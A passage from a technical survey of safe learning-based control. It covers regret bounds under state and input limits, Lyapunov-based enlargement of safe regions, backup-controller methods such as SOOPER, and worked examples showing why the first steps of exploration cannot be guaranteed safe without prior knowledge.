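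They proved regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T without limits. In their analysis, the extra cost per step is proportional to the model error plus the size of the perturbations. Without limits, it is proportional to the sum of their squares, because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. The best controller under limits is often at one of them, where the curve still slopes, so tightening that limit slightly raises the cost in proportion.

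With perturbations of size σ throughout the run, the extra cost per step is about σ + 1/(σ√T). This is smallest at σ = T^(−1/4), which gives a total of about T^(3/4) over T steps. Li and colleagues explore at constant strength for only T^(2/3) steps, which reduces the model error to T^(−1/3), and then stop the perturbations. Exploration and the remaining model error then each add about T^(2/3) to the total. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the total extra cost is 10,000 instead of 32,000.

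Li and colleagues' allowances are very cautious. If the scalar learner starts from the gain −0.3, the formula tightens the limit by at least 5,000 times the model error. An error of 0.001 therefore lowers the limit by at least 5, although it can raise the largest state by only about 0.1. They name smaller allowances as a goal for future work.

Schiffer and Janson reached √T regret for systems with one state and one input. They compare the learner with the best truncated linear controller, which applies u = Kx unless the expected next state would break a limit, in which case it applies the input that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit. For example, if the expected next state in the scalar example must stay within 1, then at x = 4 the gain −0.79 would apply an input of about −3.2 and give an expected next state of 1.64, so the controller applies −3.8 instead.

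Limits that affect the optimal controller provably make learning faster. Under a fixed gain, the recorded pairs (x, u) lie on a line. Truncation bends that line, so the data contain information about both a and b even without perturbations. If the limits are too loose to have this effect, the problem is nearly the same as the one without limits, for which √T regret is already achievable.

Hutchinson and colleagues extended the √T rate to any number of states and inputs, for limits that the state may break with a small probability. For example, a normally distributed state with mean zero exceeds 2 with probability at most 5% if its standard deviation is at most 1.22. Such a limit therefore caps the variance, so it can be added directly to the optimistic semidefinite programme of Cohen and colleagues, which already searches over covariances.

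The optimistic solution may be unsafe on the true system. The learner therefore mixes that solution's covariance with that of a known safe controller, giving the optimistic solution the largest weight that keeps the mixture safe for every plausible model. This weight rises towards 1 as the data accumulate. The controller moves slowly towards each new mixture. In a run of T steps, it covers roughly 1/√T of the remaining distance per step, which is 0.1% when T is a million.

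### Enlarging a safe region

Tightening relies on linearity, which lets errors in A and B determine the prediction error everywhere. In a nonlinear system, data from one region may provide little information about another. The learner can instead start in a small region where it has a safe controller and extend that region as it learns.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, do this with a Lyapunov function v, an energy-like quantity that certifies stability. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller lowers v everywhere in the region where v(x) is below some level c, except at the target, the state can never leave that region and eventually reaches the target.

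The true dynamics consist of a known approximate model plus an unknown error. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, estimates this error and gives a margin around each estimate, which is narrow near the data and wide far from them. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Improve the controller, and find the largest level c at which v falls everywhere in the region, even in the worst case that the margins allow.
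2. Consider the pairs of state and input in the region from which the next state must also lie in the region. Choose the pair with the widest margin.
3. Use the current controller to bring the system to that state, apply the input, and update the Gaussian process with the result.

A noiseless system with a one-dimensional state shows how the safe region grows. Suppose that under the current controller the next state is g(x), where g is unknown except that |g(x)| is at most x²/2 and g changes by at most 2 per unit of x. With v(x) = x², v falls wherever |g(x)| is smaller than |x|, so every state within 2 of zero is known to be safe. The learner visits x = 1.8 and observes a next state of 0.3. To the right of 1.8, |g(x)| is then at most 0.3 + 2(x − 1.8), which stays below x until x = 3.3. If a visit to −1.8 gives a similar result, the safe region has grown from |x| < 2 to |x| < 3.3 without the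 state ever leaving it.

An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), learned such a region by experiment from an approximate model and a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues also improved the controller, and tested their algorithm on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it upright from a large lean. The approximate model had too small a mass and no friction, so the first controller worked only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better over a larger region, and the pendulum never fell.

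The experiment used narrower margins than the theorem requires, so its safety record is empirical and not guaranteed by the theorem. The algorithm checks v on a grid of states. With 100 points per coordinate, that takes 10,000 checks for a pendulum, which has two state coordinates, and 100 million for a cart-pole, which has four.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods avoid the grid and handle larger systems, usually by keeping a backup controller ready. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, SOOPER, on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal. SOOPER starts from a cautious controller trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the cautious controller took over after that action. If the total reaches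 a fixed budget, the cautious controller acts instead. With a budget of 10, for example, it would take over if the cost so far was 6 and the forecast was 5.

In five repetitions on the car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious controller and stayed within the safety budget throughout learning. This is much stronger practical evidence than the simulated pendulum. But the guarantee bounds the expected total cost of a run, so an individual state may still break a limit. The theory also assumes resets between runs. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work limits on particular states and learning from a single trajectory.

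*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) also uses a backup controller, which takes over when a Gaussian process predicts a possible violation. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) comes closer to a guarantee for every state. It proves that, with high probability, a learner can explore an uncertain nonlinear system as far as safety permits while staying within the limits at all times.

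Another approach is to test a controller on many models drawn at random from those that fit the data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with enough draws, at least one model is probably close to the true system, in which case a controller that is safe on all of them is also safe on the true system. The proof gives a worst-case number of draws, and far fewer were enough in practice.

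### What the learner must already know

| Method | Guarantee | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | state and input within limits at every step | estimates of A and B accurate enough for a safe robust design |
| Li and colleagues | state and input within limits at every step, with high probability | one gain that stabilises every plausible model, and enough accuracy to tighten the limits |
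| Hutchinson and colleagues | each limit holds with a chosen probability at every step | a stabilising gain that meets the limits with room to spare |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | return to the target from a growing region, with high probability | a controller that works near the target, and a Lyapunov function |
| Wendl and colleagues | expected total safety cost within a budget | a cautious controller that already meets the budget |

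These starting points require more than the stabilising gain K₀ that many regret theorems assume. In the scalar example, the gain −0.3 would serve as K₀ but could not keep the state within a limit of 5. Instead of a safe controller, some methods require knowledge from which a designer can compute one. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a stabilisable linear approximation and learns only the nonlinear remainder. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, the designer can obtain the first safe region from a single Lyapunov function that works for many plausible models.

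### Why the first steps cannot be safe from scratch

Without such knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that the state stays within a hard limit. Suppose that a = 1.2, disturbances are at most 0.5 in magnitude, and the state must stay between −5 and 5. The learner knows this and knows that b is either 1 or −1, but not which. If the state is 4.5, applying no input takes it to 5.4 before any disturbance. To be sure of staying within the limit, the learner needs an input between −9.9 and −0.9 if b = 1, and between 0.9 and 9.9 if b = −1. No input is safe in both cases. Choosing at random does not help, because for at least one of the two systems, the choice is unsafe with a probability of at least one half.

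Closer to zero, the same learner can experiment safely. From x = 0, any input of up to 4.5 in size keeps the state within the limit for either sign of b, and an input of 2 reveals the sign in one step. The largest safe input shrinks as the state grows, and falls to zero when the state reaches 3.75. If the learner waits, disturbances alone can carry the state past 3.75 in six steps.

The safe experiment depends on knowing how large b can be. If b could be as large as 1,000, an input of 0.01 could push the state to 10. If the size of b is at most B, the largest safe input from zero is 4.5/B. A single test with that input is certain to reveal the sign of b only if its effect exceeds 1, which requires the size of b to exceed 2B/9. A smaller effect, combined with an opposing disturbance of 0.5, can leave the next state within 0.5 of zero, which is consistent with either sign of b. Without an upper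 limit on the size of b, the learner has no safe test input. Applying no input is not safe either, because the disturbances then make the unstable state grow.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a test that a designer can run beforehand. It considers noiseless linear systems x(t+1) = Ax(t), such as a plant under a fixed feedback rule, and assumes that the designer can choose where each run starts. Given limits on the entries of A and on the state, a linear programme finds the starting points from which every plausible system stays safe for one step. Each result rules out some systems and may make new starting points safe. The procedure either identifies A in at most n runs, where n is the number of state variables, or proves that no safe procedure can.

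With one state, a limit of 5 and a factor known to lie between −2 and 2, the learner can start anywhere within 2.5 of zero and determine the factor exactly after one step. If the factor could be any number, only x = 0 would be safe, and the learner would learn nothing about the factor by starting there. Ahmadi and colleagues also extend the one-step method to systems with inputs and bounded disturbances, but the designer still chooses the starting states. On a single trajectory, the learner must start from the plant's current state, which may be outside the region where any test is safe.
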